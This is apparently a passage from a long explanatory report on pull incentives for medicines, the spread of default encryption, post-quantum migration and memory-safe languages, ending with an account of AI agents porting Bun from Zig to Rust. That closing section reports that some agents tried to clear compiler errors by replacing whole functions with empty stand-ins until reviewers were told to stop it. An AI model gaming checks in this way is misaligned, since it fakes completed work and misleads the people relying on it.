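This approach worked better for the smallpox vaccine that doctors later used against mpox. The NIH funded early work on the vaccine, and in 2007 the US government signed a BioShield contract worth about $500 million with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for 20 million doses.

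The purchase had created a manufacturer and an approved product, but the stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses when mpox reached the United States in May 2022. Frozen doses lasted only a few years, and the government had let most of them expire while it waited for a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life. More doses were in Denmark, along with a large amount of vaccine not yet in vials, but clinics still ran short that summer.

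BioShield also bought tecovirimat, a smallpox drug. The regulator approved it in 2018 based on animal experiments and safety tests in people, because nobody can run a trial against a disease that no longer exists. Doctors gave it to many mpox patients from 2022, but a trial in the DRC showed in 2024 that it healed their lesions no faster than a placebo. It might still work against smallpox, particularly if patients took it early. But a buyer of emergency medicines often has to pay before anyone can test them on patients, so some of what it stores may not work.

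### Priority review vouchers

A government can also offer a reward other than money. When a company wins approval for a drug against a qualifying disease, the US regulator gives the company a voucher for faster review of any other drug. The voucher cuts the target time for that review from about ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it, as BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded* explains. If a company expects a drug to earn $900 million a year, selling that drug four months earlier is worth about $300 million.

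Congress introduced vouchers for medicines against neglected tropical diseases in 2007, rare childhood diseases in 2012 and security threats in 2016. Early buyers paid between $67.5 million and $350 million. The price settled near $100 million for several years, then rose to $150 million or more as new vouchers became scarcer. Bavarian Nordic sold the voucher it received for its smallpox vaccine for $95 million.

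The FDA has awarded 63 vouchers for drugs against 47 rare childhood diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). At $100 million each, the vouchers would be worth $6.3 billion, although Congress never had to approve spending on that scale.

It is doubtful whether vouchers have produced many new drugs. GAO reviewed the research in 2020 and found that the few available studies showed little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal, and companies have an interest in keeping the program. Some vouchers rewarded old work. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that doctors in India had used for more than a decade, and sold the voucher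 for $125 million. The program worked better for moxidectin, a river blindness drug that won approval in 2018 after a small nonprofit used the prospect of a voucher to attract the investment it needed.

A voucher is also worth the same whether the new drug helps a hundred patients or a million, because its value depends on which profitable drugs are awaiting review.

The program for neglected tropical diseases is permanent. The one for rare childhood diseases lapsed in December 2024, but Congress revived it on 3 February 2026. It runs until 30 September 2029, and the same law requires GAO to study its effectiveness again, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026). The program for security threats, the most relevant to biodefense, lapsed in October 2023. The regulator's commissioner has started another kind of priority voucher,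 but JD Supra's *Will Congress 'Give Kids A Chance'* notes that companies cannot transfer it. That makes it much less useful to a small company with only one drug.

### Subscriptions for antibiotics

With a subscription, a health service pays a fixed annual fee for access to an antibiotic, however much doctors prescribe. The company has a steady income and no reason to encourage overuse. England was the first to try this for antibiotics. In July 2022 it began paying for cefiderocol, made by Shionogi, and ceftazidime–avibactam, supplied by Pfizer, at up to £10 million a year each. The Pharmacist reports that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible, which works out at nearly £12,000 per eligible patient if both companies received the maximum. The fee also pays for the drugs to be available if resistance spreads, so the cost per patient is a misleading way to judge the price.

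The expanded scheme covers the whole United Kingdom. An expert panel scores each drug to determine its fee, which for England ranges from £5 million to £20 million a year. Companies must guarantee supply and may not tie their sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) gives the annual budget as £100 million.

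NHS England invited bids in August 2024 and planned to start the contracts on 1 April 2026, but it missed that date. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that suppliers should expect awards in November and contracts from the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026)).

It is too early to say whether the UK scheme has encouraged research. The first two drugs had European approval before England offered to subscribe, so the scheme cannot have caused their development. England alone is also too small a market to support a new antibiotic. Its top fee is about $27 million a year, roughly a quarter of what the company in the earlier example would need to break even.

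The US PASTEUR Act would pay much more. The 2026 version would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each qualifying drug, according to *PASTEUR v2.0 reintroduced in the US Congress* (2026) in AMR.Solutions, a newsletter by John Rex, who works in the antibiotics industry. The bill proposes $6 billion in total (Representative Buddy Carter's *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager*, 2026). If every contract lasted ten years, that would pay for two drugs at the highest rate or eight at the lowest.

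Members of both parties have sponsored the bill since 2020, but CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that it has never had a floor vote. The House sent the latest version to its committees on 4 February 2026, and LegiScan's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later step. Senators introduced their version on 24 June (Senator Todd Young, *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

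The European Union adopted a package of pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026 that includes two incentives for antibiotics (German Center for Infection Research, *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026). Member states may join a shared subscription, and the developer of a priority antibiotic can earn a voucher that extends the market exclusivity of another medicine. Governments have not yet funded the subscription. The voucher needs no budget, but it makes health systems wait longer for cheap copies of the other medicine. If they spend €1 billion a year on that medicine and copies would halve the bill, each extra year of exclusivity costs them €500 million.

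### Overpaying

Activists have complained that $3.50 a dose was more than the pneumococcal vaccine cost to make. They were probably right, and at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies stayed in the program when the price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues answer that paying too little is more dangerous than paying too much, because the companies might refuse to take part and children would go without the vaccine.

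They compare a price of $3.50 a dose with one of $2, and estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. The lower price would save $1.50 a dose, enough to buy another 0.01 years if other health programs can save a healthy year for $150. If the companies refuse the lower price, donors lose the 0.063 years but can spend the remaining $3.55 cost of each dose elsewhere, which saves about 0.024 years, for a net loss of 0.039. The higher price is therefore better if there is more than about a 25 percent chance (0.01 ÷ 0.039) that the companies would refuse the lower one.

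The case for the higher price is much stronger when donors have few other good uses for the money. If saving a healthy year costs $1,638 elsewhere, a standard the WHO has used for highly cost-effective programs, a 1.5 percent risk of refusal is enough to justify the higher price. But the vaccine program itself saved a healthy year for about $83. If donors could find other programs that good, the higher price would be justified, by the same formula, only when the risk of refusal exceeded 89 percent.

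### Choosing the wrong target

The buyer has to describe the product in advance, so the commitment may end up rewarding the wrong one. Making the eventual users pay a little helps guard against this. Countries paid 20 cents a dose for the pneumococcal vaccine, so donors would not have spent money on a product that no country wanted. This safeguard matters most for products that are years away. For example, a commitment to buy a malaria vaccine could become pointless if scientists eliminated the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

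Political pressure also leads buyers to favor products that are almost ready. Companies with a drug close to market have more reason to lobby, and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest offering several commitments at once, some for products close to completion and others for long-term goals. So far, governments have mostly chosen products close to completion, which is largely why it is still unclear whether pull incentives can produce something new.

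### Buyers who break their promise

A pull incentive works only if companies believe the buyer will pay years later, possibly under another government. In the antibiotic example, the project's value falls from $86 million to about $2 million if the company sees a one-in-three chance that the buyer will withdraw before the first payment and leave it with only ordinary sales. If the company can count on only three years of payments before returning to ordinary sales, it expects to lose $64 million.

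The UK contracts guarantee only three years at first, although the health services can extend them to as many as 15. They can also end a contract if the drug is no longer worth the fee. This protects taxpayers if bacteria become resistant to the drug, but it makes the promise less valuable to companies. By contrast, contracts under the PASTEUR Act would remain in force even if the government removed the pathogen from its list of threats (AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026)).

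Recent US decisions have given companies reason to be cautious. The rare childhood disease program was closed to new drug candidates for over a year, and the health department canceled Moderna's influenza awards in 2025. In June 2025 the US government said it would stop funding Gavi, which then raised just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted (Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out*). This did not break the pneumococcal commitment, whose donors had signed binding agreements. The World Bank had also agreed to pay Gavi on schedule even if a donor was late, so vaccine makers did not have to rely on each government's next budget.

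## How did strong encryption become the default?

Strong encryption became the default when browsers, websites and messaging apps began using it without requiring users to do anything. Researchers had published the main methods by 1978, and the United States lifted most of its export restrictions in 2000. But in 2015 most web pages loaded without encryption, mainly because website owners had to spend money and effort to encrypt them.

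### How public-key encryption works

With older kinds of encryption, two people need the same secret key, so they first have to find a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it.

The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Suppose the recipient chooses the prime numbers 3 and 11, multiplies them, and publishes the result, 33, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, divides by 33 and sends the remainder:

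4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31

The recipient decrypts 31 with a private number, in this case 7:

31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4

An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy here, but real keys use primes of about 300 digits each, and nobody has published a practical way to split their product with an ordinary computer.

Public-key methods are slow, so a browser uses them only to check a website's identity and agree on a shared key, which then encrypts everything else. If an attacker can do no better than try every possible shared key, each extra bit doubles the work. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about one second and every 56-bit key about 20 hours. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 billion billion years, yet the longer key adds almost no work for the user's computer. Public keys have to be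 longer because attackers have faster methods than guessing. An RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to be as hard to break as a 128-bit shared key.

Few defenses have as large an advantage over attackers as strong encryption, so attackers usually bypass it instead of trying to break it. They trick people into revealing passwords, or exploit coding flaws to take over a device. In 2019 spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group reached about 1,400 phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature. Spyware on a phone can read messages after the phone has decrypted them.

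### The US fight over encryption

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and the inventors of RSA followed within two years. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms export law. The researchers took legal advice and carried on. British intelligence had made the same discoveries by 1974 but kept them secret until 1997, so the public did not benefit from them during that time. Somebody else would probably have published the idea before long if Diffie and Hellman had not.

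The US government treated encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a license. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, because he feared that Congress would require companies to give the government access to private messages. PGP soon spread abroad, and federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge him with illegal export before dropping the case in 1996.

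In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. Each chip sent a data field identifying the key police would need. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this field with only a 16-bit code. With about 65,000 tries (2¹⁶), a user could find a fake field that passed the check and kept police from decrypting the call. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and foreign customers had little reason to want one that the US government could unlock.

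Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000 before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding appeals ruling.

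Zimmermann and Bernstein were mainly defending privacy and free speech, while software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere. Export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. Companies warned that foreign rivals would take their customers, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. Commercial pressure to relax the rules probably mattered at least as much as Bernstein's lawsuit against them.

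After the policy ended, programmers left export-grade encryption, with its weak keys, in many browsers and websites. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these browsers and websites into using it.

### Why most websites stayed unencrypted

Netscape introduced HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, in the mid-1990s to protect payments and passwords. Online shops adopted it because customers wouldn't otherwise have trusted them with card numbers. Most other sites had much less reason to use it.

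To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organization confirms that a public key belongs to that site. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to do it again when it expired. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of certificates were configured correctly. As with far-UVC lamps, the owner bore all the expense and effort, while much of the benefit went to visitors.

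Email encryption was even harder. In a 1999 experiment, twelve people had 90 minutes to send encrypted email with PGP. Only a third succeeded, and three sent the secret message without encrypting it. PGP had been free for eight years, so price was not the main obstacle.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

Two groups began working on free, automatic certificates in 2012. One was at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also supported Bernstein's lawsuit. The other was at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The groups began working together in 2013 and opened their service, Let's Encrypt, to the public in December 2015. Donors and corporate sponsors pay for it.

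Software on a website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate and receives a challenge, such as placing a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that the file is there, which shows that the requester controls the site, and issues the certificate. The certificate expires after 90 days, so most owners let the software renew it. No employee has to handle the request, which keeps costs low enough for Let's Encrypt to issue certificates for free. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates, and in May that year it had 13 full-time staff.

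The share of encrypted web traffic rose quickly over the same period. The table combines figures from Aas and colleagues with later ones from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The ranges mostly reflect differences between operating systems.

| Year | Share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% |
| 2019 | 72–95% |
| About 2020 | 95–99% |
| 2025, public websites only | 97% to over 99% |

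Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, credit it with significant growth in HTTPS. They are probably right about small websites, but their data suggest that it directly explains little of the rise in encrypted page loads. In 2019 about 35 percent of the million most popular sites with HTTPS used Let's Encrypt, but its certificates protected less than 4 percent of the connections they measured in a test version of Firefox. Most browsing goes to large sites, which could afford certificates and had other reasons to encrypt. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in 2013, and Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014.

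Let's Encrypt probably had a larger indirect effect. In 2018 Chrome began labeling every unencrypted page "Not Secure". That warning would have been much harder to justify if small sites had needed to pay $178 a year to remove it. In October 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site they had not recently visited. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. A few years earlier, the warnings would have been so frequent that many people would have learned to ignore them.

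HTTPS protects the connection to a website, but the website may be fraudulent. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019, and many had free certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate issuer cannot monitor what a site contains, and that browsers are better placed to warn people. Free certificates hindered anyone trying to intercept traffic far more than they helped fraudsters, who gained only a little.

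### Messaging apps

HTTPS also doesn't stop the company that runs a service from reading what its users send. End-to-end encryption does, because only the sender and recipient have the keys. Apple built it into iMessage in 2011. WhatsApp finished turning it on for more than a billion people in 2016, using a method from the makers of the Signal app. The US government had helped pay to develop that method through the Open Technology Fund, which gave Signal's developers nearly $3 million. Facebook Messenger began encrypting personal chats by default in December 2023.

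Encrypted messaging apps create and exchange keys automatically, so users don't have to understand keys as they did with PGP. WhatsApp's switch to end-to-end encryption by default probably protected more people than all the encrypted email programs before it.

### What investigators lose

End-to-end encryption also protects criminals. The British government says it needs access to encrypted data to investigate terrorism and child sexual abuse (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand*). Even with a warrant, police can't get readable messages from a company that can't read them itself. The company also can't scan those messages for abuse images, and investigators learn of many cases through such voluntary scans.

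The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from companies combining related reports, since the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Messenger's encryption probably explains some of the rest. The number of reports is a poor measure of how many children police can help. When Facebook studied two months of its own reports in 2020, copies of six videos made up more than half of the material. But some reports do lead police to a child who is being abused, and encryption will cause police to miss some of those children.

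Cryptographers mostly reply that nobody can build an entrance that only the police can use. Fifteen of them, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that a system for unlocking messages makes software more complicated and that its keys become a valuable target. Their argument gained support in November 2024, when US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

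Another proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks messages before they are encrypted. In 2022 two senior British intelligence officials argued that this could be done safely in many situations. Critics answer that a government could later expand the list of forbidden material, and that the software would make too many mistakes. If people sent a billion images a day and 1,000 of them showed child abuse, software that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 900 real cases and about a million innocent images. Matching copies of known images is far more accurate, so the objection about mistakes is strongest against searching for new images or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child.

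Police can also hack a suspect's device. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. Hacking lets police target suspects without weakening everyone's encryption, but it is expensive and depends on flaws that other attackers could use. It also doesn't help find abusers whom police don't yet suspect.

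### The British and European disputes in late 2026

The British dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user can read them. Without it, Apple keeps a copy of the keys and can give police the data. Around the start of 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, a tribunal document described the order as covering iCloud users worldwide, though police would still have needed warrants for particular targets.

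Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 instead of building the access. The government later replaced its order with one limited to British users, which Apple is also challenging. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government must confirm the original order exists, but it did not cancel the order. The final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. iMessage is still encrypted end to end in Britain, but people there cannot use the stronger protection for their backups.

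The European Union has moved the other way. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to scan for abuse material. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that in October 2025 Denmark, then leading talks among member states, proposed dropping the compulsory orders because of concerns about rights, security and reliability.

A temporary law that let companies scan messages voluntarily expired in April 2026. Cyprus, which was leading the talks by then, had warned that a gap could hinder the rescue of victims. In July the EU restored permission to scan until April 2028, but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that this rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier law had allowed.

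Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. They still disagree about other messages. Member states want companies to be free to scan all users, while the European Parliament wants compulsory scanning limited to suspects (Meister, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

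### Preparing for quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key methods in common use. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and new encryption methods cannot protect what they have already copied.

Encrypted data can therefore be exposed before the attack is possible. Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years and a capable quantum computer arrives in 2035. Any record intercepted after 2015 would become readable too soon. If the hospital changed its encryption in 2030, it would already have exposed 15 years of records.

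NIST, the US standards agency, invited researchers in 2016 to propose public-key methods that quantum computers should not be able to break, and let others attack the proposals in public. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour with an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. One lets two computers agree on a shared key, and the other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software. Ordinary shared-key encryption does not need to be replaced if its keys are at least 128 bits long, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

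NIST notes that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years. Governments have set deadlines to make this one faster.

| Organization | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US agencies, most sensitive systems | New key agreement by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US agencies, other systems | 2035 |
| Large British organizations (guidance only) | Plans by 2028, most important changes by 2031, everything by 2035 |
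| Google | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | 2027 |

An executive order of June 2026 set the US deadlines for sensitive systems, excluding national security systems, which have their own schedule. The order also calls for rules that would make many federal contractors adopt the new standards by the end of 2030. In *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, Goldberg and Voci say this may be the order's most important part, since contractors sell to other customers too. Both work for Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and sells quantum-safe protection. France will also use its purchasing power, and its cybersecurity agency will stop approving products without quantum-safe encryption from 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*.

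The new key agreement has spread much faster than HTTPS did. It protected 29 percent of human web traffic to Cloudflare at the start of 2025 and 52 percent by the end (InfoQ, 2025; Cloudflare, 2025). By December 2026 it protected 73 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. These figures cover only Cloudflare's network. Browser makers and Cloudflare could protect most of that traffic by updating their own software, without waiting for millions of website owners to act. They usually combine the new method with an older one, so an attacker would have to break both.

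Adoption is much lower where website owners have to make the change themselves. Only 18 percent of the servers behind Cloudflare's network support the new method, so a visitor's data may have quantum-safe protection as far as Cloudflare but weaker protection between Cloudflare and the website's server.

Replacing signatures has barely begun. The new ones are larger and can slow connections, and browsers, servers and certificate issuers all have to change together. The delay is less dangerous than it would be for key agreement, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to impersonate a website today. But once such a computer exists, its owner could forge a software update that devices would accept as genuine. Cloudflare had planned to finish both changes by 2029. In December 2026 it moved the date to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026).

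## Can memory-safe languages remove a whole class of software flaws?

Memory-safe languages can remove nearly all memory errors from new code, but they do not fix old code or prevent other kinds of flaw. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Attackers use these errors, among other coding flaws, to get around encryption. The best evidence comes from Google's Android phone system, where memory errors fell steeply after programmers began writing new code in safer languages.

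### Two kinds of memory error

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Suppose a program written in C reserves room for 8 characters of a user's name, and someone enters 12. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 4 characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the program.

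Reading past the end of a space in memory is dangerous too. The Heartbleed flaw, which researchers found in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. That memory sometimes included the private keys that protected the server's traffic.

A use-after-free error happens when a program releases memory and then goes on using it, although something else may now be stored there. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, lists several that he and his colleagues fixed in Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript outside a browser. In one, Bun recorded a message's location in memory, ran some of the user's code, and then sent the message. If the user's code had released that memory in the meantime, Bun could send the wrong data or crash.

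### How Rust prevents them

In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves. Java and Python do it automatically, but the extra work this adds while a program runs makes them poorly suited to the core of an operating system. Rust, a language that Mozilla sponsored and whose first stable version came out in 2015, offers similar protection against memory errors without that extra work. It is a substitute technology for C and C++, much as low-enriched uranium is for weapons-grade reactor fuel.

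In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but only while the owner exists. While one part is changing a value, no other part may read or change it. The compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, checks these rules and will not build a program that breaks them. It would reject a safe Rust version of Bun's message error, because the code would free memory that another part has borrowed.

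Ownership rules cannot catch most buffer overflows, because the amount of data is often unknown until the program runs. Rust programs therefore check each access as they run and stop if it falls outside the reserved space. An attacker may still be able to crash the program but cannot use the error to take control of it.

Memory safety does not help when a program works as written but its logic is wrong. In 2021 attackers found that they could take over many servers by getting them to record a particular line of text. The flaw, Log4Shell, was in a logging tool written in Java, which is memory-safe. A memory-safe language also does not stop someone from logging in with a stolen password.

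Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which permits a few operations that the compiler cannot check. They need this to control hardware or call a library written in C. A mistake in an unsafe block can cause the memory errors that Rust otherwise prevents.

### The Android figures

Memory errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025. He published that figure about two months before the end of the year but expected it to change little. His data cover changes to both Google's own code and open-source code in the Android platform.

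The share of vulnerabilities that involve memory can mislead, because it also falls when other flaws become more common. The number of memory vulnerabilities is better evidence. In Android, it fell by more than three-quarters, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). If the numbers and shares describe the same set of vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and roughly 150 in 2024, so its total fell by only about 30 percent.

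Vander Stoep also compares how often the flaws occur in each language. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. He cautiously describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, but chance cannot explain much of the gap, because the figure's 95 percent confidence interval runs only from about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, which is a bigger problem because people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if it contained a hundred times as many flaws as Google has found, it would have 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

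The one flaw was a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of a component that decodes images. Google caught it before public release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they are less error-prone because programmers review unsafe blocks more carefully and the compiler still makes most of its checks inside them.

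At Google, medium and large changes in Rust were also about a quarter as likely as changes in C++ to need reversing, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review. A company that adopts Rust may therefore save some of its own money, unlike the buyer of a far-UVC lamp.

All of this evidence comes from Google's description of its own program. Outsiders can count the vulnerabilities that Google publishes, but they cannot check how long its staff spend on reviews. Teams also chose which language to use, so the comparison of languages was not an experiment. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, which removes some of the possible bias. Google also improved its other defenses over the same years, so Rust does not account for the whole fall.

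### Why the total falls without a rewrite

Android still contains a lot of C and C++. Memory vulnerabilities fell anyway because people kept fixing old ones while programmers added fewer new ones.

Suppose a company's software has 1,000 hidden memory flaws. Each year its staff find and fix a quarter of them, and new code adds 250, so the total stays the same. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens if the company starts writing half or all of its new code in a language that prevents such flaws.

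| Years since the change | No new code is memory-safe | Half is | All is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 875 | 750 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 781 | 563 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 711 | 422 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 619 | 237 |

If programmers write new code in a memory-safe language, the total number of flaws falls by 76 percent in five years, even if nobody rewrites any of the old code. Rewriting the oldest code first would be a poor use of effort, because its programmers have had the most time to find its flaws.

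The total falls this quickly only if someone keeps looking for flaws and users install the fixes. A cheap camera that never receives updates will keep every flaw it was sold with. AI systems that find flaws could speed up the decline, provided defenders use them before attackers do. The remaining flaws are also likely to be the hardest to find, so the later decline may be slower than in the table.

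### Moving responsibility to the makers

Software makers decide which language to use, but their customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. Customers usually cannot inspect the code and have to install every fix themselves. Since 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued that makers should take on more of this burden, an approach it calls "secure by design".

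In May 2024 CISA launched a voluntary pledge with 68 companies, and more than 250 had signed by the end of the year. They promised to work toward seven goals within a year of signing, including ending the use of default passwords and making it easier for customers to install fixes. Another goal was to measurably reduce at least one whole class of vulnerability. Memory errors were an obvious candidate, but a company could choose a different class and keep writing all its software in C.

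The results are hard to judge because companies chose their own measures and reported on their own progress. The first signers' year ended in May 2025, with no penalty for missing a goal. By then the two advisers who led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had left CISA. In June 2025 CISA and the NSA published new advice in favor of memory-safe languages. But that month President Trump also canceled a plan to make companies that sell software to the government submit proof of secure development, so the campaign now depends mostly on persuasion.

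The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for most software and connected devices sold there, with exceptions such as cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Makers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From 11 September 2026, the act requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

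The act requires makers to repair a product for five years, which gives them a stronger reason to avoid flaws. It does not require Rust, so makers can decide whether a new language is the cheapest way to avoid them. Whether this works will depend on enforcement, which has barely begun.

### Billions of lines of old code

Companies and governments still rely on billions of lines of C and C++. Sumner estimates that porting Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code well. At that rate, a billion lines would take one engineer about 5,600 years. The engineers would also introduce new mistakes into programs that had worked for decades, and many of the people who wrote those programs have retired.

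Developers can also rewrite only the most exposed parts of a program, which takes less work than rewriting all of it. The Chromium browser project, for example, has replaced the components that read PNG images, web fonts and a common data format called JSON with Rust versions. These components handle files from any website a user visits, so an attacker can easily reach them.

Automatic translation could make larger rewrites affordable. A tool called C2Rust converts C into Rust that behaves the same way, but most of the result is unsafe code because the tool copies C's way of handling memory. In 2024 DARPA announced a program called TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. This is hard because C code does not specify which part of a program owns a piece of memory or how long the memory must last, so a translator has to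 work this out from the rest of the program. TRACTOR combines language models with conventional software analysis and tests the resulting tools in public competitions.

### The Bun port

Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run its programming tool, Claude Code. In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents port all of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

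He first spent about three hours with the model on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires and Zig does not record. After a trial on three files, Sumner had the agents translate all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

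None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and some agents tried to remove them by replacing whole functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The agents then fixed failing tests until the full test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

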